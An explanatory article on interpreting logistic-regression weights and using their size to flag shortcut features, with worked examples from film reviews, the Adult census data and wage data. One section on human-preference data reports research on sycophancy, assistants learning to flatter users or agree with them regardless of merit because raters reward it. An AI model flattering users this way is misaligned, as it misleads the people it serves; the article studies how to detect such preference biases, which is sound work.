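# Using the size of linear-model weights to flag spurious features

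## What does a weight in logistic regression measure?

Logistic regression is a statistical method for estimating the probability that something belongs to one of two classes, such as the probability that an email is spam or that a film review is favourable. It is old and simple, and people still use it partly because the fitted model is easy to interpret. The model has a number, called a weight, for each input, and the weights show which inputs move the prediction and in which direction.

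The weights in a logistic regression are a natural place to look for shortcuts, which are inputs that predict the right answer in the training data without being a proper reason for it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, describes medical models that used hospital identifiers or image quality to diagnose pneumonia or dementia. A large weight on an input like that can suggest that something has gone wrong, but how strongly depends on what the weight measures, which is less than most readers assume.

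### From word counts to a probability

The inputs are called features. A feature is any measurable property of an example, such as how often a word occurs in a review. The answer to predict is the label, which is 1 for the positive class and 0 for the negative. Training consists of running an algorithm over many examples with known labels and choosing a weight (also called a coefficient) for each feature. To score a new example, the model multiplies each feature x by its weight w, sums the products, and adds a constant b, the bias or intercept:

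z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The total z can be any number, so the model passes it through the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns it into a probability between 0 and 1.

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, work through a short film review with six features and weights invented for the purpose:

| Feature | Value in the review | Weight | Product |
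|---|---|---|---|
| Positive words ("great", "nice") | 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Negative words | 2 | −5.0 | −10.0 |
| Contains "no" | 1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| First- and second-person pronouns | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Contains an exclamation mark | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Logarithm of the review's length | 4.19 | 0.7 | 2.93 |

With a bias of 0.1 the total is 0.833, and the logistic function turns that into a 70% probability that the review is favourable.

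The total is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of the positive class divided by the probability of the negative class. Here the odds are 0.70 to 0.30, or about 2.3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.3 is 0.833. Raising a feature by one unit, with the others held fixed, adds its weight w to the log-odds and so multiplies the odds by eʷ. For example, replacing one neutral word in the review with "great" raises the count of positive words from 3 to 4 and leaves the length unchanged. This multiplies the odds by e^2.5, about 12, taking them from 2.3 to 28 and the probability from 70% to 97%. Replacing the neutral word with a negative one instead multiplies the odds by e⁻⁵, about 0.007, which leaves the review with less than a 2% chance of being favourable.

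Weights in real studies are usually smaller. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026) includes a logistic regression of whether language models answered financial questions correctly. The weight on the number of reasoning steps was 0.332, and e^0.332 is about 1.39, so each additional step was associated with 39% higher odds of a correct answer.

How much a 39% rise in the odds changes the probability depends on the starting point. It takes a 50% chance to 58%, a rise of 8 percentage points rather than 39, but it takes a 90% chance only to about 93%. The effect varies because the curve from features to probability is S-shaped, as UCLA OARC's *Logistic Regression in Stata* (2026) explains. The slope of the curve is w × p × (1 − p), where w is the weight and p is the probability. The slope is a quarter of the weight when p is one half and approaches zero as p nears 0 or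 1. A weight has the same effect at every starting point only on the log-odds scale.

### Reliance, association and legitimacy

In the textbook example, Jurafsky and Martin describe a weight as showing "how important that input feature is to the classification decision", and they call negative words about twice as important as positive ones. That is right per word, but "important" is too broad a term. In the review itself, the negative words contributed 10 in total and the positive words 7.5, which is far from double. The table also doesn't show whether people who write "great" liked the film, or whether counting words is a sound way to judge a review.

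Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, sort out the confusion by asking, for each sense of the word, what it would take for a feature to be unimportant. Their scheme has more branches than linear weights need. Someone looking at a weight may want to know three things:

- How does the fitted function respond to the feature?
- How does the feature relate to the label in the data?
- Is that relation a legitimate basis for the label in the world?

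**Reliance** is how much the model's output changes when someone changes one feature and holds the others fixed. In the definition Raskutti and colleagues use, a feature has no functional relevance if two inputs that differ only in that feature always produce the same output. They distinguish a feature that is irrelevant everywhere from one that is irrelevant only near a particular input, and from one where the slope is zero at a single point. In a neural network, a feature can have no effect on the output for one image and determine it for the next. In a linear model the three cases are the same, because the slope of the log-odds is the feature's weight, w, at every input. A zero weight therefore means zero reliance everywhere, and with any other weight, a change of d units in the feature changes the log-odds by exactly w × d.

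So for a linear model there is nothing to argue about here. The weight gives the reliance exactly, in the feature's own units. (Comparing a feature in dollars with one in years takes a standardised weight, which is the weight times the feature's standard deviation.)

**Association** is the statistical relation between one feature and the label, ignoring the other features. It is a property of the data and does not depend on any trained model. If a feature has no association with the label, knowing that feature alone does not change the label's probabilities.

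A feature can have an association even when the model does not rely on it at all. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from US health-survey records of 25,535 people. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index, so the model's reliance on it is zero, and an attribution method that follows the weights gave it zero credit. A second method, which accounts for correlations in the data, gave it credit because body mass index is correlated with features the model uses.

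Looking at features one at a time can also miss features that predict the label only in combination. Raskutti and colleagues give the example of two independent coin flips with a label of 1 when the coins differ. Neither coin alone is associated with the label, but together they determine it. Logistic regression misses this relationship too. Given enough data, its best weights for the two coins are both zero, because no weighted sum can express whether they differ. The zero weights accurately describe the fitted function, but not how the labels arose.

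**Legitimacy** separates core features from spurious ones. A core feature is a proper basis for the label and should keep predicting it in new settings. A spurious feature, or shortcut, predicts the label in the training data but is not a proper basis for it and may stop predicting it elsewhere. Researchers use several competing definitions, but these are enough to start with. *DDB* (2025), a paper on correcting spurious correlations in image classifiers, gives the example of telling blond people from everyone else in a set of celebrity photographs. Hair colour is the core feature. Most of the blond people in the photographs are women with long hair, so gender and hair length also predict the label, and a classifier trained on these photographs can learn to use them.

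Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the task. The standard example, which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses throughout, is sorting bird photographs into landbirds and waterbirds, where the waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. The background is spurious if the aim is to classify the bird by its own characteristics. Classifying by habitat would make the background core and the bird's features the shortcut, even though the images and labels would be the same. The association between waterbirds and water holds in nature as well as in the dataset, unlike an association with a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures.

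A strong association also doesn't show that a feature is core. *FiLoRA* (2026) measured how much information various features carried about film genre in the MM-IMDb dataset. Visually prominent features of appearance and environment carried more than several features that were mostly core. Genres were almost as easy to tell apart with the core features removed as with the spurious ones removed. Theorists avoid this problem by defining which features are spurious, which nobody can do with real data. For example, the model in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) splits each input into two halves and lets the label depend on only one of them, so the spurious half is known from the start.

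Raskutti and colleagues call a feature causally irrelevant if intervening on it doesn't change the distribution of the label. For example, the background of a duck picture is causally irrelevant because a duck pasted onto a forest is still a duck. If an experimenter assigns a feature at random, having no association with the label is equivalent to having no causal effect on it. Most training data don't come from such experiments, so the two can differ.

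The disputes about weight size, then, are about association and legitimacy. Much of the trouble comes from people unknowingly turning a true statement about reliance into a claim about the data or the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) is about this habit in business research, where researchers rewrite statements about how a model's prediction varies with a feature as statements about how the outcome varies.

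The most useful way to rank features depends on whether the reader wants to explain a model or find the features that affect the outcome. Chen and colleagues compared a ranking that followed the model's weights with one that spread credit among correlated features. In their first example, a logistic regression predicted loan defaults, and applicants wanted to lower their predicted risk. The weight-based ranking multiplied each weight by the applicant's distance from the average on that feature. Setting its top features to their averages cut the predicted log-odds of default far faster than following the other ranking. In the second example, the researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes, fitted a linear model, and tried to recover the 40. Here the weight-based ranking did worse, because the model had selected some genes from correlated groups and left out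 others that mattered just as much.

Finding shortcuts is awkward because the auditor needs to know both what this particular model does and whether the model should use the feature.

### Where the weights come from

To see how facts about data turn into weights, it helps to have a case in which one can write the answer down. Suppose the two classes are equally common, and that within each class the features follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve extended to several dimensions. The classes have different averages but the same spread. Four symbols describe the situation:

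- μ₁ and μ₀ are the lists of average feature values in the positive and negative class.
- δ = μ₁ − μ₀ is the list of gaps between those averages, one gap per feature.
- Σ is the covariance matrix within a class, a square table with one row and one column per feature. Each feature's variance (its standard deviation squared) sits on the diagonal. The other entries record how pairs of features vary together.
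- Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of that matrix, the matrix version of dividing by Σ.

By Bayes' rule, when the classes are equally common the log-odds for an example x are the log of its density in the positive class minus the log of its density in the negative class. For a Gaussian with average μ, the log density is −½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) plus a constant, where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row so that the multiplication works. Expand this for both classes and subtract. The constants cancel, and so does the term −½xᵀΣ⁻¹x, because both classes have the same Σ. That was the only term with squares of the features in it. What remains is

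log-odds = δᵀΣ⁻¹x − ½(μ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₁ − μ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₀)

This is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so the weights are

**w = Σ⁻¹δ**

*Linear discriminant analysis* (Bloch, Davenport and Romberg, 2024) does the same algebra for the classical method of that name, which estimates the averages and Σ from the data and plugs them into the formula. If one class is more common than the other, only the constant changes.

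If two features are uncorrelated, Σ is diagonal, so inverting it replaces each variance with its reciprocal, and each weight is the feature's gap divided by its variance. Suppose both features average 0 in the negative class and 1 in the positive class, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The variances are then 1 and 4, the weights are 1 and 0.25, and the constant is −0.625. Adding one unit to the first feature multiplies the odds by 2.7, but adding one unit to the second, noisier feature multiplies them by 1.28, even though both features have the same gap between the classes.

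In this case, the features with nonzero weights are the ones associated with the class. A feature whose average is the same in both classes gets a weight of zero, and any other feature gets a weight with the same sign as its gap. This holds because the covariance matrix has zeros off the diagonal. When features are correlated, the inverse of that matrix combines their gaps, so the weight on one feature also depends on the others.

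Logistic regression chooses the weights and the constant that make the observed labels as probable as possible, without estimating μ or Σ or assuming anything about how the features are distributed. If the classes are Gaussian with a shared Σ, the fitted weights still approach Σ⁻¹δ as the data grow, and their random scatter halves each time the number of examples quadruples. *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?* (Lee and Wang, 2012) sets out this large-sample theory, building on a 1975 analysis by the statistician Bradley Efron. The theory applies to logistic regression without a penalty (a term added in training to shrink the weights).

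Logistic regression uses data less efficiently when the classes are far apart. When the classes overlap enough that the best possible rule errs 16% of the time, logistic regression is about 90% as efficient as linear discriminant analysis. When the best rule errs only 2% of the time, it is 34% as efficient, so it needs roughly three times as many examples to do as well.

The weights also depend on the training loss. Lee and Wang show that a linear version of boosting, another common way to train a classifier, converges to exactly half of Σ⁻¹δ. In the example above, the weights would be 0.5 and 0.125, and the dividing line between the classes would stay the same. The eʷ reading of a weight therefore applies to logistic regression but not to every linear classifier.

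Real features are rarely Gaussian, and word counts are not. The lecture notes for Stanford's machine-learning course CS229 include another case that leads to the logistic form, in which the counts in each class follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for how often a rare event occurs. A word's weight is then the logarithm of the ratio of its average counts in the two classes. A word that appears an average of 0.6 times per favourable review and 0.2 times per unfavourable one gets a weight of ln 3, about 1.1, so each occurrence triples the odds that a review is favourable.

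Logistic regression still returns a weight when no such assumption holds. Penn State's *Connection between LDA and logistic regression* simulates a single feature whose distribution in each class is a mix of two bell curves. The fitted weight for class 1 was −1.33, so each extra unit of the feature multiplies the fitted odds of class 1 by about a quarter. As the feature goes from 0 to 1, the fitted probability of class 1 falls from 42% to 16%, while the true probability, calculated from the curves that generated the data, rises from 24% to 37%.

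## How is the size of a weight used to flag a shortcut?

A linear model's weights give its reliance on each feature, so sorting them by size shows which features the model leans on most, provided the features are on comparable scales. A weight screen treats the top of that list as suspects. It has four steps:

1. Fit a logistic regression to the training data.
2. Rank the features by absolute weight. The sign doesn't matter, because a shortcut can point to either class.
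3. Pick a cutoff and flag the features above it.
4. Inspect the flagged features, or delete them and train a new model without them.

The first two steps take a few lines of code. People differ over where to put the cutoff and what to do with the features whose weights exceed it.

### Where to put the cutoff

The weights in Jurafsky and Martin's film-review example are useful for comparing cutoffs. Ignoring signs, they are 5.0 for negative words, 2.5 for positive words, 2.0 for an exclamation mark, 1.2 for "no", 0.7 for length and 0.5 for pronouns, with a mean of 1.98.

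| Rule | Cutoff | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff | 1 | Negative words, positive words, exclamation mark, "no" |
| Top two | None | Negative words, positive words |
| The mean | 1.98 | Negative words, positive words, exclamation mark |
| 1.25 times the mean | 2.48 | Negative words, positive words |
| Twice the mean | 3.97 | Negative words |

The exclamation mark looks more like a shortcut than anything else on the list, but only the looser rules flag it. The strictest rule flags only the negative words, which are good evidence that a reviewer disliked a film.

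A fixed cutoff is easy to interpret, since a weight above 1 multiplies the odds by more than 2.7 per unit of the feature. Taking the top k features suits an auditor who has time to check k of them, but it flags k features even if the data contain no shortcuts. A cutoff set at a multiple of the mean adjusts to the general size of the weights, but it gives some odd results.

The popular Python library scikit-learn implements several of these rules in *sklearn.feature_selection.SelectFromModel*, which uses the mean as its default cutoff, accepts multiples such as 1.25 times the mean, and can cap the number of features. But people use it for the opposite purpose: it keeps the features at or above the cutoff, on the assumption that large weights mark useful features. Someone looking for shortcuts with the same cutoff would remove exactly those features, and you can't tell from the weights which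 choice is right.

Another variant uses an L1 penalty, so training minimises the usual error plus the sum of the absolute weights multiplied by a strength, λ. As λ grows, more weights become exactly zero, and the screen flags the features whose weights are still nonzero. Scikit-learn's default cutoff in this case is 0.00001, which only separates the nonzero weights from the zeros. The analyst still has to choose λ, which determines how many features the screen flags.

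In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) flags features whose weights are fragile. Fomin trained classifiers on examples from 18 datasets to detect malicious prompts to language models, using features of the models' internal activity. Some datasets contained only malicious prompts and others only benign ones, so any formatting quirk that identifies one of these datasets also predicts the label.

To find such quirks, Fomin refitted the logistic regression with each dataset left out in turn and divided each feature's new weight by its original one. The lowest of these ratios is the feature's retention. Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.8 in the full fit but only 0.1 when a collection of office emails is left out. Its retention is at most 0.125, which means that most of its weight depended on the emails. A retention near 1 means that leaving out any one dataset barely shrinks the weight, and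 a negative retention means that leaving out at least one dataset changes the weight's sign. By this rule, 28% to 44% of the top features were shortcuts, depending on the language model. The method needs data from several identifiable sources, which many projects don't have.

### The case for screening by weight

The main advantage of this method is that one quick fit gives a weight for every feature, whereas testing features individually takes an experiment for each. Ranking the features by the size of their weights can also flag one that nobody suspected, which a list of likely shortcuts from experts would miss.

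*Fairness is Not Flat* (Rodriguez-Alvarez, 2026) compares the computation needed for a weight screen with that needed for Just Train Twice, a well-known method for reducing a network's dependence on shortcuts. Just Train Twice trains one network, finds the examples it gets wrong, and trains a second network in which those examples count for more. A weight screen replaces the first network with a logistic regression. The auditor also gets the names of suspect features, which Just Train Twice does not provide.

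The other argument is that neural networks tend to learn simple predictive features before complicated ones. Researchers call this simplicity bias, and Rodriguez-Alvarez cites a 2020 paper by Harshay Shah and colleagues for it. A logistic regression can use only simple features, meaning ones that push the log-odds steadily in one direction. If a shortcut is that simple, the logistic regression will probably give it a large weight and a deep network will probably learn it early, so the large weight gives advance warning about the deep network. This method misses a shortcut that exists only in a combination of features, like the two coin flips.

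Rodriguez-Alvarez argues that shortcuts are simple while true causal relationships in human behaviour are complicated. If so, a large linear weight would be a sign of a shortcut and not just of a simple feature. The paper doesn't test this premise, and negative words in a film review are a counterexample, because they are a simple feature that does reflect the reviewer's opinion.

### Capital gains in the Adult census data

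Rodriguez-Alvarez's main experiment applies all four steps of the screen to *Census Income* (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 1996), a standard dataset usually called Adult. The dataset has 48,842 records from a 1994 census database and 14 features, including age, education, occupation, hours worked and capital gains (profits from selling assets such as shares). The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

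The screen is an ordinary logistic regression, although the paper calls it a "Topological Auditor". The cutoff, τ, is twice the mean absolute weight:

τ = 2 × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)/d

where d is the number of features. On the Adult data τ was 8.71. Capital-Gain had an absolute weight of 23.63, a figure that depends heavily on the column's scale, and so the screen flagged it.

The paper labels its networks D = 9 before the deletion and D = 8 after it, where D is presumably the number of inputs. If so, the nine absolute weights sum to about 39. Capital-Gain accounts for 60% of that and the other eight average about 1.9, so Capital-Gain stands out by any of the rules in the table above.

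Rodriguez-Alvarez deleted the column and trained neural networks with a hidden layer on the remaining features. Networks with few hidden neurons did poorly, but those with 16 or more reached an accuracy of about 82.7%. Rodriguez-Alvarez interprets this as evidence that, without the shortcut, the network had to learn more complicated relationships among the remaining features. About 76% of the people in the dataset earn $50,000 or less, so always predicting a low income would give an accuracy of about 76%.

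Accuracy can't show whether a network has stopped using shortcuts, so Rodriguez-Alvarez also edited the records of people with low incomes and counted how often the prediction flipped:

| Edit to a low-income record | Network with Capital-Gain | Network without it |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a massive capital gain | 100% flipped | 0% flipped |
| Change marital status to "Husband" | 21.18% flipped | 7.66% flipped |

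The 0% was certain before the test began, because a network can't respond to a column it never receives. The 100% shows that the original network relied on capital gains, but it doesn't show how much ordinary gains mattered, because the inserted gains were enormous. Whether the network was wrong to use capital gains at all is a separate question, since they are a form of income.

The "Husband" result is more interesting because the deletion didn't guarantee it. The flip rate fell by almost two-thirds, which Rodriguez-Alvarez takes as a sign that removing one shortcut made the network use better reasons in general. That may be right, but Rodriguez-Alvarez reports only one number for each network, with no repeated runs from different random starting points, and doesn't test deleting a different column, such as age or hours worked. If that reduced the "Husband" flips just as much, the improvement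 couldn't be attributed to the screen's choice of column.

For comparison, Rodriguez-Alvarez fitted a model with an L1 penalty (λ = 0.05). Its weights on education and hours worked went to zero, and it relied on "Husband" alone. (L1 penalties often keep one of several correlated features.) The paper presents this as a catastrophic failure, which it is for predicting incomes. But the L1 model arguably did well as a screen, because it singled out "Husband", a feature that the twice-the-mean rule left in place and that still flipped 7.66% of the predictions afterwards. The paper treats a dominant weight as a failure here, although it counted one as a successful detection in the other model.

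The paper also tested the screen on synthetic data, where the label depends on whether two inputs differ and an artificial shortcut predicts the label directly. The screen found the shortcut. This is close to the best possible case for the screen, because the two inputs don't help logistic regression predict the label, so the shortcut is the only useful feature.

### The arithmetic of twice the mean

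The cutoff is twice the mean absolute weight, so whether a feature is flagged depends on the other features' weights as well as its own. With this cutoff, the rule always flags fewer than half of the features. Suppose the absolute weights of d features sum to S, which makes the cutoff 2S/d. If k features exceed the cutoff, their absolute weights sum to more than k × 2S/d. That sum can't exceed S, so k must be less than d/2.

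Fewer than half of the features can exceed the cutoff, however many shortcuts the data contain. With nine features, the rule can flag at most four. With two, it can't flag either, even if one weight is a million times the other.

The rule also flags features when none of them is related to the label. Suppose the fitted weights are pure noise, following a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. The mean absolute weight is then σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ, so the cutoff is about 1.60σ. About 11% of a bell curve lies further than that from its centre, so the rule would flag about 110 out of 1,000 unrelated features.

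Changing the multiple trades one problem against the other:

| Cutoff | Most features it can flag | Share of pure-noise weights flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The mean | Fewer than all | 42% |
| 1.25 times the mean | Fewer than 80% | 32% |
| Twice the mean | Fewer than half | 11% |
| Three times the mean | Fewer than a third | 1.7% |

Adding irrelevant features can also change which of the original features the rule flags. If four features have weights of 3, 2, 2 and 1, their mean is 2 and the cutoff is twice that, or 4, so the rule flags none of them. If six irrelevant features are then added, each with a weight near zero, the mean falls to about 0.8 and the cutoff to about 1.6. The rule now flags three of the original four features, even though the model relies on them no more than before.

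This can happen without anyone deliberately adding junk. The Adult dataset has 41 possible countries of origin. For a logistic regression, an analyst would normally split this column into one yes-or-no column per country. If most of these got small weights, they would lower the cutoff for age, education and everything else. Merging the countries into a few regions would raise it again.

A very large weight has the reverse effect: it raises the cutoff, which can keep other features from being flagged. If the Adult model did have nine inputs, leaving Capital-Gain out of the average would have lowered the cutoff from 8.71 to about 3.9. Any feature with a weight between those two values would then have been flagged. Running the screen again after deleting Capital-Gain might catch such a feature, although refitting the model would change the weights.

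Using the median, which scikit-learn also offers, protects against a single huge weight but does worse with the useless columns. Once six of the ten weights are near zero, the median is also near zero, so the screen flags all four of the original features.

Capital-Gain's weight was 2.7 times the cutoff, so its flag was not a fluke. The number of other columns matters more for a feature whose weight is near the cutoff, because it can determine whether that feature is flagged.

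### Weights fitted to human preferences

Researchers read weights in much the same way when they study how people judge chatbots. Companies train AI assistants partly on comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the one they think is better. The assistant learns to produce the kind of response that people pick. If people often pick responses for a bad reason, such as being flattered, the assistant can learn to produce more responses that appeal to them for that reason.

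Logistic regression can be used to look for shortcuts before any training. Its features are the differences between two responses, and its label is which one won.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used this method to study sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to tell users what they want to hear. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. The language model GPT-4 compared each pair of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. Each feature was +1, −1 or 0, depending on which response had more of it. The fitted model predicted the human choice 71.3% of the time on comparisons it hadn't seen, about as well as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

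Even the most influential features raised the chance of winning only from 50% to about 56%, which corresponds to a weight of roughly 0.24. A fixed cutoff of 1 would therefore have flagged nothing. Matching the user's beliefs drew attention because it ranked among the most predictive features.

Sharma and colleagues tested how stable this ranking was by refitting the model six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and then again with individual features hidden. Matching the user's beliefs stayed near the top throughout, though authoritativeness sometimes ranked higher. That entry combines two features, agreement with beliefs the user stated and agreement with beliefs the user only implied. Sharma and colleagues reported them together because they couldn't reliably separate their effects using the data. If both weights are positive, combining them also gives the entry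 an advantage over single features in the ranking.

Truthfulness also had a positive weight. A reader can tell that truthfulness is a good reason to prefer a response and that flattery isn't, but that judgement comes from outside the regression. Agreeing with the user is harder to classify, because users are often right.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) took up that problem in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They measured agreement in hh-rlhf and two other datasets and used an AI grader to judge whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They compared win rates without holding other features fixed, so their results show association rather than a weight. In hh-rlhf, the preferred response was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a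 website where the public compares chatbots, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries.

In hh-rlhf, much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was appropriate. The gap in favor of the more agreeable response was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and 3.4 for invalid claims about morality or relationships. In Chatbot Arena, however, the gap for those invalid claims was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment it was −2.3, so people slightly preferred the less agreeable response. A single weight on "agrees with the user" averages over all these kinds of claims. The hh-rlhf weight is therefore evidence that agreement helps a response win, but weaker evidence that flattery does.

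Sharma and colleagues had to decide in advance which features to measure. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) applied a newer method to seven datasets. It finds the features automatically with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each pair of responses with a handful of active features out of 32. A language model then writes a description of each feature. Finally, a logistic regression predicts the winning response from each feature, with the features standardised and the difference in length held fixed. The features with the largest absolute weights count as the most important.

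On Chatbot Arena, the most important feature was refusing the user's request, which lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type, raised it by 19 points. Movva and colleagues read the comparisons that produced the refusal weight and found that many of the refusals were correct. In those cases, the user had asked for something toxic, one response refused, and people voted for the other, which complied.

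Another flagged feature was an emphasis on environmental sustainability, which lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points in Community Alignment. The examples suggest that this was because sustainability wasn't relevant to the prompts. It seems less likely that the annotators didn't care about the environment, since 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The weight was still worth finding, because a model trained on the data might learn to avoid the subject even where it matters.

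Movva and colleagues kept the refusal feature but reversed the human verdict on up to 1,000 of the comparisons where it was strongest. They then trained a model to score responses. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would get 25%, and its performance on other skills held steady. Safety improved as they reversed more verdicts, a dose-response pattern that the "Husband" result in the Adult study lacks.

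Chatbot Arena uses weights to correct its own rankings. The site computes its scores with a logistic regression in which each chatbot has a weight that represents its strength. In 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four features for style: length and the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. Each is the difference between the two responses divided by their total, and then normalised. Responses of 500 and 520 words would differ by 0.02 before normalisation, and responses of 20 and 40 words by 0.33, although the gap is 20 words in both cases. (The site counts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

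Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, refitted the model in April 2025 with extra features for emoji and tone. The weights on the original four changed little:

| Feature | August 2024 | August 2024, without length | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | Left out | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| Bold passages | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.014 |

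Length had by far the largest weight. One extra unit of length on the normalised scale raises the odds of winning by 28%, which takes a 50% chance to 56%. In both full fits, a cutoff of twice the mean would flag only length. Among the new features, negative tone had the largest weight, at −0.043, and very positive tone had a weight of 0.029. Emoji had almost no effect.

The middle column shows that deleting a flagged feature can shift its influence to another. When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists more than tripled, because longer responses tend to contain more lists. LMSYS therefore keeps the style features in the regression, where they can absorb the effect of style, and bases its rankings on the chatbots' own weights. With all four style features included, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

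LMSYS acknowledges that this may remove too much. A response that explains its reasoning is longer and may also be better, so some of the weight on length probably reflects quality.

The site, now called Arena, still works this way. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 it added features for two more biases it had noticed in a new batch of votes. One was towards the response on the left of the screen, and the other was towards chatbots from the same company as the chatbot that had written the earlier part of the conversation. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a competing leaderboard that also controls for how long a response takes to load.

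Style weights may not carry over from one kind of task to another. In August 2025 Arena found that style affected votes differently when chatbots searched the web, and it went back to ranking those chatbots without the style features while it studied the difference.

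## How do units, penalties and sample size change a weight?

The weight of 23.63 on Capital-Gain means little unless we know the unit capital gain was measured in. One unit could be a dollar, a thousand dollars or the whole range of the column, and the weight would be different in each case even if the model made the same predictions.

Dividing a feature by c multiplies its weight by c, because

w × x = (c × w) × (x ÷ c)

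The product of the weight and the feature value stays the same, so the log-odds and predicted probabilities do too. Rescaling a column doesn't change which models logistic regression can fit, so without a penalty the fitted model is the same, just written in different units.

Gelman (2007), in *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*, gives the example of regressing the logarithm of men's earnings on their height. The weight is 0.024 with height in inches, 0.00096 in millimetres and 1,549 in miles.

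A weight screen compares the sizes of weights directly, so changing a feature's units can change which features it flags. In the film-review example, first- and second-person pronouns had the smallest weight, 0.5. Counting pronouns in tens would raise their weight to 5, as large as the weight on negative words. A rule that flags the two largest weights would then flag pronouns instead of positive words.

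### Union membership and wages

The usual remedy for differences in units is to multiply each weight by its feature's standard deviation. Scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* shows how much this can matter, using a 1985 survey of 534 American workers. It uses linear regression to predict the logarithm of the hourly wage, but a change of units affects the weights of a logistic regression in the same way.

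| Feature | Raw weight | Standard deviation | Standardised weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a union member | −0.117 | 0.38 | −0.045 |
| Male | 0.091 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| Education (years) | 0.055 | 2.6 | 0.14 |
| Experience (years) | 0.035 | 12.4 | 0.43 |
| Age (years) | −0.031 | 11.7 | −0.36 |

(The last column is approximate, because the standard deviations are for all 534 workers and scikit-learn fitted the model to only some of them.)

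Union membership has the largest raw weight, but that weight compares members with non-members, the largest possible difference on that feature. The weight on experience compares workers only one year apart, although their experience ranges from 0 to 55 years. After the conversion, the weight on union membership is about a tenth of the weight on experience, and age, experience and education have the three largest weights.

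### Capital gains per standard deviation

Rodriguez-Alvarez doesn't state how the study scaled the Adult columns, so the size of the Capital-Gain weight could mean several things. YData, a data-software company, profiled 32,561 of the records, which helps narrow down the possibilities. Capital gains range from $0 to $99,999, with a mean of $1,078 and a standard deviation of $7,385. Almost 92% of people have no capital gains.

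If the Capital-Gain column was in dollars, a weight of 23.63 would mean that each extra dollar multiplied the odds of a high income by 18 billion, which is absurd. If the study had already divided the column by its standard deviation, an extra $7,385 would have that effect, which is also hard to believe. Another common method is to rescale every column to range from 0 to 1. One unit of Capital-Gain would then span $0 to $99,999, and each extra $1,000 would multiply the odds by about 1.27, which is far more reasonable.

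Suppose that is what happened. The standard deviation on the new scale is 7,385 ÷ 99,999, or 0.074, so the standardised weight is

23.63 × 0.074 ≈ 1.75

This weight is still large, since an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds by almost 6, but its lead over the other features is much smaller. Husbands make up 41% of the records, so a yes-or-no column for them has a standard deviation of 0.49. A raw weight of about 3.6 on that column would match Capital-Gain, yet it would fall well below the study's cutoff of 8.71.

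Capital-Gain would probably still be flagged after standardisation. With nine inputs, its standardised weight of 1.75 is more than twice the mean as long as the other eight average less than 0.76. Those eight have raw weights averaging about 1.9, and most would also shrink considerably, since on a 0–1 scale the standard deviation is 0.19 for age and 0.13 for hours worked. But Capital-Gain might no longer have the largest weight.

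### Objections to standardising

Many statisticians dislike standardised weights. Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986), in *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations*, objected to their use as measures of effect. A standard deviation measures how much the people in a particular study differ, not how strongly a feature acts on the outcome.

Gelman lists several related objections. One, from the political scientist Gary King, is that changing a feature's range changes its standardised weight even if the underlying model stays the same. In the Adult records, for example, 159 people have a Capital-Gain of exactly $99,999, which looks like a cap on the recorded value. They are 0.5% of the records but account for 88% of the feature's variance. Without them, the standard deviation would be about $2,560, and the same effect per dollar would give a standardised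 weight of 0.6 instead of 1.75.

Johan Bring raised another objection in a 1994 paper, that a standardised weight combines two mismatched quantities. The weight describes a change in one feature with the others held fixed, while the standard deviation measures how much the feature varies when the others vary too. In the wage data, the standard deviation of experience is 12.4 years. But for the workers whose records scikit-learn prints, experience equals age minus years of education minus six. Nobody can gain 12 years of experience while their age and education stay the same, so the standardised weight of 0.43 refers to a change that doesn't happen.

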